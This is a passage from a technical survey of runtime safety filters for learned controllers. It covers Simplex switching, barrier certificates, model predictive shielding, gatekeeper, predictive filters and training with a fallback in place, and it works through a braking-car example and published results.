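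They tested this on simulated cars on the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. Computing the first region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, each extension took less than a second, and a check without an extension took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap needed many extensions, but later laps needed only about 40 each. In 15,000 control cycles of a test that started without any region, a widened box of width 0.25 led to 2,945 extensions and 123 takeovers by the fallback. A width of 1 led to 803 extensions but 268 takeovers, because more of the attempted proofs failed.

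If the fallback itself is unsafe from a new state, the tool tries to repair it by searching for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back to the recoverable region. It checks each candidate by reachability analysis before adding it, and adding a patch never invalidates an earlier proof. In the most demanding test, the initial fallback could only stop the car, and only when the car was near the centre line and pointed along the road. The tool built the rest from patches that turn the car to one heading and then to another. Ten laps took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing these repairs in a simulator before deployment.

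These proofs are fast largely because the model is simple. Its car is a point that can change speed instantly and face in only 36 directions. It therefore has no stopping distance, which is what made the example of the car and the wall difficult. The tests are good evidence that automatic extension and repair work, but a fallback for a real racing car would need a model with more variables, and its proofs would be slower.

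### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves that a set is invariant using a condition that only has to be checked on the set's boundary. Suppose the set consists of the states where a function h is zero or more. Nagumo's theorem states that, under mild smoothness conditions, a system that starts in this set never leaves it if and only if h is not decreasing at any state where h = 0. For the braking car, h is the spare distance d − v²/(2b), which stays constant under full braking.

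For more complicated machines, a computer can search for h among polynomials. It looks for coefficients that make each expression required to be nonnegative a sum of squares. For instance, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y². The search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. This method works directly only if the model is also polynomial, but an engineer can often make it so by replacing an angle with its sine and cosine, which adds one variable.

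Every added variable makes the polynomial much longer. In *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026), converting a robot model from five variables to six raised the number of terms in a degree-4 polynomial from 126 to 210. A degree-8 polynomial in eight variables has 12,870 terms. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (2026) illustrates the current limit with an eight-variable quadrotor. A single large optimisation ran out of memory at every degree tested, but a sequence of smaller ones produced a controller with a proved probability of at least 0.978 of reaching its goal safely within 20 steps. This guarantee is weaker than an invariant set because it is probabilistic and covers only a short horizon. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*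 (2026) uses sums of squares to enlarge a fallback's invariant set under command limits, and leaves systems with more variables to future work.

### Theorem proving in differential dynamic logic

Grid solvers and semidefinite programs use rounded numbers, so a tiny error can invalidate what looks like a proof. Theorem proving avoids this by deriving the result from logical rules, with software checking every step. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for statements about programs that control physical systems. For the car, one such statement is that if b > 0, v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2b), then d stays at or above 0 while the car brakes at rate b to a stop. Because b is a symbol, one proof covers every car and road surface, and engineers only have to supply a value of b they can justify.

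The method has no fixed limit on the number of variables, but it takes skilled work. Someone usually has to supply the invariant, and the remaining arithmetic can take a computer too long as formulas grow. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* uses reachability analysis to calculate the invariant set and a formal proof to confirm it.

### Black-Box Simplex

All these methods prove the fallback safe before the machine runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that no direct method exists for designing a trusted fallback when the model or the constraints are nonlinear. They instead check each of the fallback's plans at run time, so the fallback can be a neural network or any other program that hasn't been proved safe.

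At each time step, the learned policy proposes one command. The fallback extends it into a plan, a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and should end somewhere safe. A decision module then simulates the plan on a model of the machine. If the machine stays safe throughout the plan and while the last command repeats forever, the module stores the plan in place of the old one. If the plan fails this check or arrives too late, the module keeps what remains of the old plan. The machine then executes the first command of the stored plan.

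The proof shows that the system always has a safe plan. The system starts with one, and only another safe plan can replace it. After the system follows a safe plan for one step, the rest of that plan is still safe. The proof assumes nothing about the learned policy or the fallback, but it requires that the decision module never accept an unsafe plan. A module that rejected every plan would also meet this requirement, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem about performance, under which the policy keeps full control if its commands never rule out a safe plan, the fallback finds such a plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts it.

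In Mehmood and colleagues' first case study, simulated robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The researchers deliberately cut short the numerical optimisation in both controllers to produce errors. With 12 robots, the module rejected the proposed plan ten times, but every robot still reached the other side, and the smallest separation was 1.724 units. In a test with seven robots and uncertain positions and velocities, the module used zonotopes instead of the simulation and checked all 28 state variables in about 1.5 milliseconds. When the uncertainty came from disturbances at every step instead, the check took about 2 milliseconds.

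However, the module's test for permanent safety in this study can accept plans that lead to collisions. It accepts a plan if the robots keep a safe distance until the plan ends and the straight paths they then follow do not cross. Suppose one robot moves north at 0.1 units per second while another, starting 5 units to its west and half a unit to its south, moves east at 1 unit per second. Their paths never cross, yet after five seconds the robots are 1 unit apart, which counts as a collision. The theorem still holds, but this module does not meet the theorem's condition. Calculating the smallest future distance between each pair of robots would fix the test.

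The second case study used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft with 16 state variables each. The fallback came from a version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, that compresses its large lookup table into neural networks. ACAS Xu was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues applied it to groups. With three aircraft converging on one point, the original ACAS Xu let two pass within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to a minimum of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the original ACAS Xu forced much larger detours and kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet for Black-Box Simplex. With 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, the original ACAS Xu failed, while Black-Box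 Simplex kept a separation of at least 1,500.5 feet.

No grid or polynomial method could prove in advance that a fallback is safe for a system with 240 variables. Black-Box Simplex can handle that many because it checks only the path the aircraft would take from their present state. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. A single processor could therefore simulate 15 aircraft only about seven seconds ahead between decisions, but crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. Real aircraft would need faster or parallel computation, or they would often fall back on stored plans. The F-16 runs also included no disturbances.

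### A learned manoeuvre into a certified set

A finite plan keeps a system safe indefinitely only if it ends in a state where the system can remain safe. Hobbs and colleagues list some safe behaviors that engineers know without calculation: a car can park, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can coast around another on an elliptical orbit without using fuel. They warn that the sets of states these behaviors occupy may have no volume, so the slightest push moves the system out. Engineers then need either a controller that returns the system to the set or a larger invariant set around it.

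Yun and colleagues' method, PS2-RL, combines a small certified set with a learned way of reaching it. The set is the Lyapunov ellipsoid described above, and linear feedback keeps the machine inside it. Everywhere else, the fallback is a neural network trained to bring the machine into the ellipsoid quickly without breaking a safety rule. In training, a run that arrives safely after N steps receives a reward of βᴺ, where β is slightly below 1, and any other run receives zero. With β = 0.99, the reward is 0.90 for arriving after 10 steps and 0.61 after 50.

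The recoverable region is the set of states from which this fallback brings the system into the ellipsoid within a fixed time and keeps it safe on the way. In the one-variable example, suppose engineers have certified only |x| ≤ 1. Ten steps of full command bring any state up to 3.93 into this interval, even under the worst disturbance. Twenty steps would raise the limit to close to 4.5.

The learned manoeuvre needs no proof because a computer simulates it from the present state at each step, and the state counts as safe only if the simulation succeeds. A badly trained network shrinks the region that counts as safe and makes the fallback more intrusive, but it does not make an unsafe state count as safe. The policy that performs the task needs no proof either, because a safety filter called a backup control barrier function restricts its commands to those that keep the manoeuvre available.

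Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same reasoning while a neural network is still learning the manoeuvre. They start with several hand-designed fallbacks and add the network as another. A state counts as recoverable if any of these fallbacks can reach a certified set from it, so an untrained network adds few recoverable states but cannot remove any. In their inverted pendulum example, the recoverable region grew as the network improved.

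Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks whose target paths deliberately break the safety rules. In the first, a vehicle modelled with three variables had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane. With the learned manoeuvre, 33% of the tested states were recoverable, compared with 23% for a hand-designed one, and the typical sideways tracking error fell from 0.97 m to 0.53 m. In a separate test with a longer time limit, the recoverable region covered 98% of the safe set computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on the cross-section examined.

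In the second task, a quadrotor modelled with ten variables had to stay under a 3 m ceiling while tracking a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 m. The share of relevant states from which the fallback could recover rose from 60% to 84%, and near the ceiling it rose from 35.5% to 69.3%. The position error fell from 1.34 m to 0.59 m. All 10,000 test flights were safe, as they were with the hand-designed manoeuvre. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter after training, none of the flights were safe. When they trained the policy without the filter and added it afterwards, every flight was safe but tracking was 41–45% worse.

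Training the quadrotor's manoeuvre took 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and each decision in operation took 0.62 milliseconds. The computation needed to simulate the manoeuvre and its sensitivity to the starting state grows with the cube of the number of state variables, whereas the computation needed for a grid grows exponentially. The method can therefore probably handle more than ten variables, but Yun and colleagues did not test it on a larger system or a real machine.

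### What still needs a proof

Both approaches give engineers less to prove, but the proof must still be complete. They have to prove that the final set is invariant within the command limits, that the machine starts with a safe plan, and that the software performing the check is correct.

A computer checks a simulated trajectory only at intervals, and the system might break a rule in between. Rabiee and Safari therefore also require a safety margin, equal to half the interval multiplied by the greatest speed at which the state can change and by how sharply the safety function varies with the state. For the car at up to 20 m/s, checked every 0.1 seconds, this margin is about 1 m of distance to the wall.

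The disturbance is harder to deal with. PS2-RL's guarantee assumes an exactly known model without disturbances. In the one-variable example, a simulation without disturbance from x = 4.9 brings the deviation below 1 after 21 steps, so the state passes the check. With a constant disturbance of 0.1, the deviation exceeds 10 after 15 steps under the same fallback. To rule this out, the check must follow every state that the disturbance bound allows, as Mehmood and colleagues did with zonotopes for their robots.

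## Deciding when the fallback takes over

A fallback that engineers have proved safe still needs a rule for when to take over. At every check, the computer receives a command from the learned policy and must execute it, change it or run the fallback instead. The main rules differ in how much computation they require before the machine runs and how often they interrupt a policy that would have stayed safe anyway.

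### Switching on a precomputed set

The Simplex switch uses a recoverable region that engineers have computed in advance. Hobbs and colleagues give this logic for each check:

1. From the current state x and the policy's command u, calculate the state x′ that the machine would reach by the next check.
2. If x′ lies in the recoverable region, execute u.
3. Otherwise, execute the fallback's command.

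By the induction described earlier, a machine that starts in the region stays there.

Suppose the policy may accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s² and the computer checks every 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s, accelerating at the full 2 m/s² until the next check covers 2.01 m and raises the speed to 20.2 m/s. Full braking from that speed takes another 40.8 m, so the computer allows the command only if the wall is at least 42.8 m away. The table shows what happens when a car starts 45 m from the wall with a policy that always accelerates.

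| Time | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance needed to accelerate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 45.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 42.8 m | The car accelerates |
| 0.1 s | 43.0 m | 20.2 m/s | 43.6 m | The fallback brakes |
| 4.1 s | 2.2 m | 0 m/s | – | The car has stopped |

Checking only the current state would not be enough. At 40.5 m and 20 m/s the car can still stop, but after another 0.1 seconds of acceleration it cannot.

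Phan and colleagues list three ways to carry out the check. With a deterministic model, the computer can simulate one step. With disturbances, it can compute the set of states reachable in one step and require the whole set to lie in the region. The method that needs the least computation shrinks the region by the furthest the state can move between checks, then tests only the current state. It is also the most cautious, because a single margin has to cover the worst case. If the car can reach 40 m/s, the margin is 5.6 m, so at 20 m/s the fallback would brake at 45.6 m instead of 42.8 m.

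The switching condition in Hobbs and colleagues' introductory example has its inequality backwards, so anyone who copies the formulas should reverse it. As printed, the fallback runs deep inside the safe set and the policy runs near the edge, which is the opposite of what their text describes.

### Simulating the fallback at every check

For many machines, the precomputed region is much smaller than it could be. Model predictive shielding, which Bastani introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), needs only a small invariant set, such as the states in which a robot stands still. At each check, the computer simulates the policy's command for one interval and then the fallback for up to N steps. If the simulated machine breaks no rule and ends in the invariant set, the computer applies the policy's command. Otherwise it uses the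 fallback.

The induction now concerns a path instead of a region. The computer accepts a command only after simulating a safe path from the next state into the invariant set. If it rejects the following command, the fallback drives the machine along that path, and the rest of the path remains safe after every step. For the car, simulating the brakes gives the same 42.8 m threshold because the stopping-distance formula is exact.

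Hobbs and colleagues describe the same algorithm as a simulation-based Simplex filter. They add that when an obstacle moves or the model changes, the computer only has to update the simulation, whereas a precomputed region would have to be computed again. However, predictions become less accurate as the simulated path gets longer. Engineers can shorten the path by computing a larger invariant set in advance.

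*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a model learned from data to determine whether a state is recoverable, which gives a probabilistic guarantee. It still assumes that engineers already have a linear fallback and an invariant set for it.

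### Searching for a later moment to switch

Model predictive shielding checks only whether the fallback could safely take over at the next check, so it can override a policy that is about to do something sensible. Suppose the car has the gentler fallback from earlier, which brakes at 2.5 m/s² and needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s. The policy cruises at 20 m/s until the wall is 50 m away and then brakes at 5 m/s², which would stop the car 10 m short of the wall. The fallback takes over at about 82 m from the wall, before the policy would have braked, because after one more interval of cruising the fallback could no longer stop the car in time.

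The gatekeeper algorithm also considers later switches. Agrawal and Panagou describe it in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025). At each planning step, the computer does the following:

1. For each switching time T between zero and a search horizon, simulate the policy for T seconds and then the fallback.
2. Discard every candidate that breaks a rule or fails to end in the invariant set.
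3. If any candidates remain, commit to the one with the latest switching time. Otherwise, keep the plan committed earlier.
4. Follow the committed plan until the next planning step.

As in Black-Box Simplex, a machine that starts with a safe plan always has one, because only another safe plan can replace it. Agrawal and Panagou also allow choosing among the safe candidates by criteria other than the latest switching time.

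In the car example, after 2 seconds of hard braking the car is 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, where the gentle fallback can barely stop it in time. With a search horizon of 3.6 seconds, the computer can find this switch to the fallback from 82 m away, so the policy keeps control throughout. A horizon of 2 seconds would be too short, and the fallback would take over at about 80 m.

Looking further ahead makes the safety proof depend on what the policy will do. During part of the approach, the fallback alone could not prevent a crash, and the car is safe only because the policy will brake. The computer must therefore be able to simulate the policy, and the car must then follow the simulated commands. If the policy adds random noise to its commands or changes during training, the computer must store the planned commands and replay them.

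### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A switch reacts to a slightly unsafe command in the same way as to a reckless one. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. Like a barrier certificate, it is a function h that is zero or more inside a safe set, and the filter limits how quickly h may fall. Schoellig and colleagues give the condition for a computer that acts in steps:

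h(x′) ≥ h(x) − α(h(x))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. If h(x) is zero or more, the right-hand side is too, so the next state is also in the safe set. The filter executes the command closest to the policy's command among those that meet the condition, usually by minimising the squared difference. The proof requires every state in the safe set to have at least one allowed command that meets the condition.

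For the car, h can again be the spare distance, which full braking leaves unchanged, so a suitable command always exists. With α(r) = r, the filter may use up all the spare distance in one step. At 43.0 m and 20.2 m/s, where the switch brakes fully, this filter cuts the acceleration from 2 to about 0.4 m/s². The car then has no spare distance left, so it must brake fully and stops right at the wall. With α(r) = 0.1r, the spare distance can shrink by at most a tenth per step, so braking builds up gradually but starts much earlier. At 20 m/s, the filter starts to limit the acceleration 68 m from the wall, and at 45 m it makes the car brake at 3.7 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues call such filters minimally invasive because they keep each correction as small as the chosen h and α allow, although they don't minimize how often they correct the policy.

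For most machines, nobody has a formula for h. A backup control barrier function instead computes h by simulating the fallback. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define h(x) as the smallest of the safety margins along the fallback's path from x and the margin by which the path ends inside the invariant set. In continuous time, the condition becomes ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. The filter applies a condition of this form at a finite number of points along the path, and it needs derivatives to calculate how the present command would shift each point. If the command enters the model linearly, finding the closest allowed command is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

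When the margin at one of these points reaches zero, the condition keeps it from falling further, so the fallback's path stays safe. The machine executes the corrected command, and the fallback runs only in the simulation.

Applying the condition to every point separately is stricter than applying it to the smallest margin, and a poor choice of α can leave no allowed command. For example, if the car is 45 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, with α(r) = 0.4r per second, the condition on the present distance limits its speed towards the wall to 0.4 × 45 = 18 m/s. No acceleration can change the speed instantly, so the program has no solution, although the car could still stop in time. Engineers need to choose α to avoid this and decide what the machine does if the solver fails. Running the fallback is a natural choice, since the computer has just simulated it.

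### Planning a new rescue at every step

A predictive safety filter computes a fallback plan at each step instead of simulating a fixed fallback. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that searches for a sequence of commands u₀, …, u_{N−1} that keeps every predicted state and command within the limits and brings the machine into a terminal safe set after N steps. Among the sequences that meet these conditions, the filter looks for one whose first command, u₀, is as close as possible to the policy's command. The machine executes u₀, and the filter repeats the search at the next step. If a safe sequence can start with the policy's command, the filter leaves that command unchanged.

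The proof uses the tail of the old plan. After the machine has executed u₀, the other N − 1 commands still lead to the terminal set. If the computer cannot find a new N-step plan, it solves the problem for N − 1 steps, for which the tail is one solution. If it fails to find an N-step plan again at the next step, it plans for N − 2 steps, and so on. By the time no steps are left, the machine is in the terminal set, where a simple controller keeps it safe. If the terminal set is invariant, the computer can always extend the tail by one command, so the N-step problem always has a solution.

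In the car example, the terminal set could be the states in which the car is standing still in front of the wall. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 4 seconds, so the plan needs at least 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. With 20 steps, the filter could not allow speeds above 10 m/s. With a long enough plan, the filter cuts the acceleration to about 0.4 m/s² at 43.0 m, just as the barrier function with α(r) = r does.

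To allow for errors in the model, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits along the plan. The state predicted i steps ahead must stay within a fraction 1 − εᵢ of each limit, where ε₀ = 0 and εᵢ₊₁ = εᵢ + ε√(ρⁱ). The number ρ describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation from the plan, and ε is a design choice. They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing upright without passing 185°, which is 5° beyond vertical. With ρ = 0.99, ε = 0.02 and 20 steps, the final predicted state had to stay within 62% of the limits. A longer plan is not always better, because at 58 steps the same formula would leave no room within the limits.

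The pendulum swung upright after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of data, without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the policy broke the limits. The theorem shows that for every ε there is some model error small enough for the guarantee to hold, but it does not give a value for that error. The values for the pendulum were chosen by sampling simulations, so the guarantee depends on those samples.

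If an unexpected disturbance pushes the machine to a state with no safe plan, the basic problem has no solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) softens the limits by computed amounts so that the problem has a solution from every state and the machine can recover.

This flexibility requires computation. Schoellig and colleagues note that the predictive filter solves an optimisation problem over N steps, which is nonconvex if the model is nonlinear, whereas a control barrier function covers only one step. They describe model predictive shielding as a variant of the predictive filter that simulates a fixed fallback instead of optimising. This takes less computation, but may miss a way to keep the system safe that an optimiser would have found.

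### How often each rule interrupts the policy

Kim and colleagues compare three of these filters by their filter-inactive sets, the states in which each filter leaves the policy's command unchanged. They show that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper, limited to one switching time. Any state that passes the shielding test therefore also passes gatekeeper's test if gatekeeper's search includes that time. They also prove that gatekeeper leaves the command unchanged wherever the backup control barrier function does, except possibly at the edge of the barrier function's inactive set.

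These results compare decisions made in the same state. Over a whole run, the filters lead the machine to different states, so a filter with a larger inactive set may not intervene less often in total. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran two simulations, each with five random starting conditions.

In the first, a robot had to travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The fallback drove the robot into a pocket in the side wall. In the second, a car followed a clear motorway lane next to a lane containing another vehicle, and the fallback moved the car to an empty lane further over. The table shows the share of time steps in which the policy's command went through unchanged.

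| Filter | Hallway | Reached the end of the hallway | Motorway | Mean computing time, hallway and motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 and 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 and 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 and 3.6 ms |

Checking gatekeeper's switching times in parallel reduced its computing time to 1.3 ms in the hallway and 3.0 ms on the motorway without changing its behaviour.

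On the motorway, the policy only had to continue straight ahead. The other two filters still changed lanes, because they assessed the policy's safety by checking whether the fallback's lane change would work if it started almost immediately. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". It affects every filter that checks whether a particular fallback manoeuvre is available, since the policy may be safe even when that manoeuvre is not available. gatekeeper reduces the problem by allowing the manoeuvre to start later, but it still requires one to be available at some point within its horizon.

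The comparison favours gatekeeper in some respects. Panagou helped develop the algorithm and co-wrote the comparison, and both scenarios have a fallback that is temporarily unsafe or unhelpful while the policy is fine. But in the earlier example of a car that accelerates towards a wall, waiting only makes braking harder, so gatekeeper would accept no more commands than model predictive shielding. In the percentages, a tiny correction by the barrier function also counts as much as a complete takeover. Hobbs and colleagues recommend measuring the size and timing of interventions as well as their number.

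How much interruption is acceptable depends on the people who use the machine. For Auto GCAS, the system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive, the requirements put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers used the results to decide that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

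Engineers can also delay intervention by giving the machine several fallbacks. The related system for avoiding other aircraft evaluates nine manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe a common approach in which the computer waits until only one manoeuvre remains available, then starts it.

### Returning control to the policy

Phan and colleagues write that in the traditional Simplex architecture, the fallback stays in control once it has taken over. This is reasonable if the takeover revealed a software bug, but a learned policy may only have made one poor choice in a difficult state. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the policy's command passes the check again, from latched systems, which wait for a separate release condition. Auto GCAS is latched and ends its recovery once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

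The car that stopped 2.2 m short had a latched fallback. An unlatched one would brake for one second, slowing the car to 15.2 m/s, and the policy's acceleration would then pass the check again. Accelerating for one interval would use up almost all the spare distance. The fallback would then brake to a stop about 4 cm from the wall, and the policy would edge the car forward in the remaining space. This behavior is safe in the model but would be uncomfortable for most passengers.

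Returning control too early can also cause chattering, in which the controllers alternate rapidly. In the earlier one-variable system, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, suppose the policy always applies the full command of +1. The command is allowed only while x is at most 2.83, because a larger deviation could leave the safe interval of ±4.5 in one step. With no disturbance, the policy acts in about one step out of seven if the fallback returns control as soon as it can, and in three steps out of eleven if the fallback keeps control until x is back to zero. The controllers also switch less often in the second case. Waiting longer gives the policy more time in control because the fallback reduces the deviation slowly near the edge, where the deviation grows fastest on its own.

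Hobbs and colleagues warn that chattering can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make a ride unpleasant. To avoid it, Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning control to the policy. For an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas, they simulated the policy from the current state and returned control only if the fallback would not have to take over within the next T steps. For their rover, they returned control once the state was far enough from the nearest state in which the fallback would take over. (Their printed formula uses the distance to the farthest such state, apparently by mistake.) Neither condition affects safety, because the computer still checks every command after the policy regains control. In their experiments, the behaviour was not very sensitive to the choice of T or the distance threshold.

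Filters that correct commands usually act more smoothly than switches, but their commands can still fluctuate at the edge of the constraints. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) penalizes rapid changes of command in the filter's objective. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) blends the two controllers, partly because abrupt takeovers disrupt learning. The machine executes (1 − λ) times the policy's command plus λ times the fallback's, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows.

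The fallback's safety proof does not necessarily hold for blended commands. An equal mix of accelerating at 2 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s² brakes at only 1.5 m/s², which is too little for a car with no spare stopping distance. Cao and colleagues calculate λ from an approximate limit on the probability of an unsafe command, so a hard guarantee still requires a check that gives the fallback full control when the blended command would take the system out of the recoverable region.

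### Fallbacks that keep the machine safe but never finish

In Kim and colleagues' hallway, the robot with model predictive shielding went back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. Its safety proof doesn't rule this out, because a robot that stays in the pocket forever is still safe. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) observe in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that filters that act only at the last moment can leave a robot oscillating at the edge of the safe set or stuck in one place.

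One remedy is to look ahead for a better safe action. If the computer cannot verify that the policy is safe for the next N steps, it simulates how the policy and the filter would interact from the current state. It then uses the results to update a temporary copy of the policy's table of action values, giving higher scores to detours that are both safe and useful. The filter still checks the chosen action, which preserves the safety guarantee. In grid-world tests, looking a few steps ahead was sometimes enough to find the best path. The method is guaranteed to converge to the best safe behaviour only if the model is complete, the surroundings do not change and N is large enough to cover all reachable states.

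A standard way to ensure progress in control theory is to require stability as well as safety. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds such requirements to the predictive filter. Depending on the version, the filter guarantees that the machine will either get within some bound of its target or converge to it fully. The paper demonstrates the method on a driver-assistance task in which a car must follow a reference path.

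Sometimes engineers already have a slow controller that provably reaches the goal and want a learned policy to speed it up without losing that property. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, propose a rule for this called CALF-Wrapper. It needs no model of the machine. Instead it uses the critic, a network trained alongside the policy that estimates the return the policy will earn from each state. The computer remembers a reference value, which starts as the critic's estimate for the initial state, and at each step does the following:

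1. If the machine is in the goal set, run the fallback.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's estimate exceeds the reference value by at least a threshold ν, run the policy and raise the reference value to the new estimate.
3. Otherwise, run the policy with a small probability ρₜ, and the fallback the rest of the time.

The proof shows that the policy acts only a finite number of times. Malaniya and colleagues cap the critic's estimate, so it can rise by ν only a limited number of times. If it starts at −200 and the cap is 0, for example, ν = 0.5 allows at most 400 such increases. The probabilities ρₜ must add up to a finite number, so with probability one the random choices also select the policy only finitely often. With ρₜ = 0.99ᵗ, they select it at most 100 times on average. After the policy's last step, the fallback has permanent control. Since the fallback reaches the goal from any starting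 state with probability at least 1 − ε, the policy and fallback together do too.

This result does not limit how long the machine takes to reach the goal. A second theorem bounds the probable arrival time, but only if the fallback approaches the goal at a known minimum rate. Malaniya and colleagues report that in four simulated tasks, the wrapper reached the goal as often as was possible and still performed well.

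The wrapper does not prevent constraint violations. If the car's goal were a parking space beside the wall, the policy could crash on the way during one of its permitted steps, and a warning from the critic would not be guaranteed. The proof also requires a fallback that reaches the goal from every state, so it does not cover a fallback that only brakes.

Engineers can get both properties by combining the wrapper with a Simplex switch, if they have a single fallback that keeps the machine inside a recoverable region and reaches the goal from every state in it. The policy then acts only when the wrapper selects it and its command passes the safety check. The machine stays in the region by the Simplex induction. The safety check can only reduce the number of steps in which the policy acts, so the fallback still eventually takes permanent control and brings the machine to the goal.

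## Training the policy with the fallback in place

Engineers can train a policy without the filter and add it when they install the policy on the machine, or they can run the filter throughout training. Adding it later is simpler, but the policy then hasn't been trained with the filter's corrections, which made tracking worse in Yun and colleagues' quadrotor tests. Training with the filter avoids this problem and keeps the machine safe while the policy explores. Engineers then have to decide what happens to an unsafe command, what the learning algorithm records about it, and whether to penalize the policy when the filter intervenes. The safety proof holds whatever they decide, but these decisions strongly affect what the policy learns.

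### Replacing, projecting or masking a command

The car in the earlier example is 43.0 m from the wall at 20.2 m/s, and its policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². The car can still stop in time if it accelerates at no more than about 0.4 m/s² until the next check, so the safe actions run from −5 to 0.4 m/s².

With action replacement, the system executes a safe action that need not resemble the one the policy proposed. This is usually the fallback's command, here full braking, but it can also be chosen at random from the safe range. Choosing at random requires knowing the whole range, whereas the fallback supplies one safe action without a search. Krasowski and colleagues also describe a variant by Alshiekh and colleagues in which the policy ranks several actions and the system executes the highest-ranked safe one.

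With action projection, which control barrier functions and predictive safety filters usually use, the system executes the safe action closest to the proposal, here 0.4 m/s². As before, this leaves the car at the edge of the safe set, with full braking as its only safe action. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row likewise left very few safe actions. Small rounding errors also sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, so the system still needed a stored plan or a fallback.

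With action masking, the policy can choose only among safe actions. Suppose the car's policy picks from five accelerations, −5, −2, 0, 1 and 2 m/s², with probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 40%. If the last two are unsafe, masking removes them and scales up the probabilities of the others to 25%, 25% and 50%. The computer has to check every action at every step, which is practical for a short list of actions.

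Masking a continuous range is harder. Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the full range to fit the safe one, but their formula requires both to be boxes with the same centre. The car's full range is centred at −1.5 m/s². The largest safe range with that centre runs from −3.4 to 0.4 m/s², so the policy could no longer brake fully. Once the car has to brake harder than 1.5 m/s² to stay safe, no safe range has that centre.

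Each method also changes which actions the algorithm tries. Projection oversamples actions at the edge of the safe range, and replacement with the fallback oversamples full braking. Random replacement spreads the attempts evenly over the safe range, which helps exploration but makes less use of what the policy has learned.

### What one transition teaches the policy

At each training step, the algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When the filter intervenes, the algorithm can store either the action the policy proposed or the one the machine executed.

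Suppose the system replaces the car's proposed acceleration with full braking. A tenth of a second later, the car is 41.0 m from the wall at 19.7 m/s. The reward is −0.1, because the designers subtract one point for each second of the trip. The table shows the records the algorithm could store. Where a record includes a penalty for the intervention, the penalty is one point.

| Record | Action and reward | What the policy can learn from it |
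|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | +2 m/s², −0.1 | Proposing to accelerate here slows the car and costs nothing extra |
| Proposed action with penalty | +2 m/s², −1.1 | Proposing to accelerate here slows the car and costs an extra point |
| Executed action | −5 m/s², −0.1 | Braking here slows the car |
| Both | −5 m/s², −0.1 and +2 m/s², −1.1 | Braking slows the car, and proposing to accelerate costs an extra point |
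| Neural Simplex | −5 m/s², −0.1 and +2 m/s², estimated reward | Braking slows the car, and accelerating would have led to a different, simulated state |

If the training data record the proposed action, they describe the car and its filter together. When the filter replaces acceleration with braking, proposing either action leads to the same next state and reward, so only the penalty gives the policy a reason to learn to brake. Data that record the executed action describe the car correctly with or without the filter, but they don't show what would have happened if the car had accelerated, so the algorithm may continue to overestimate the value of accelerating.

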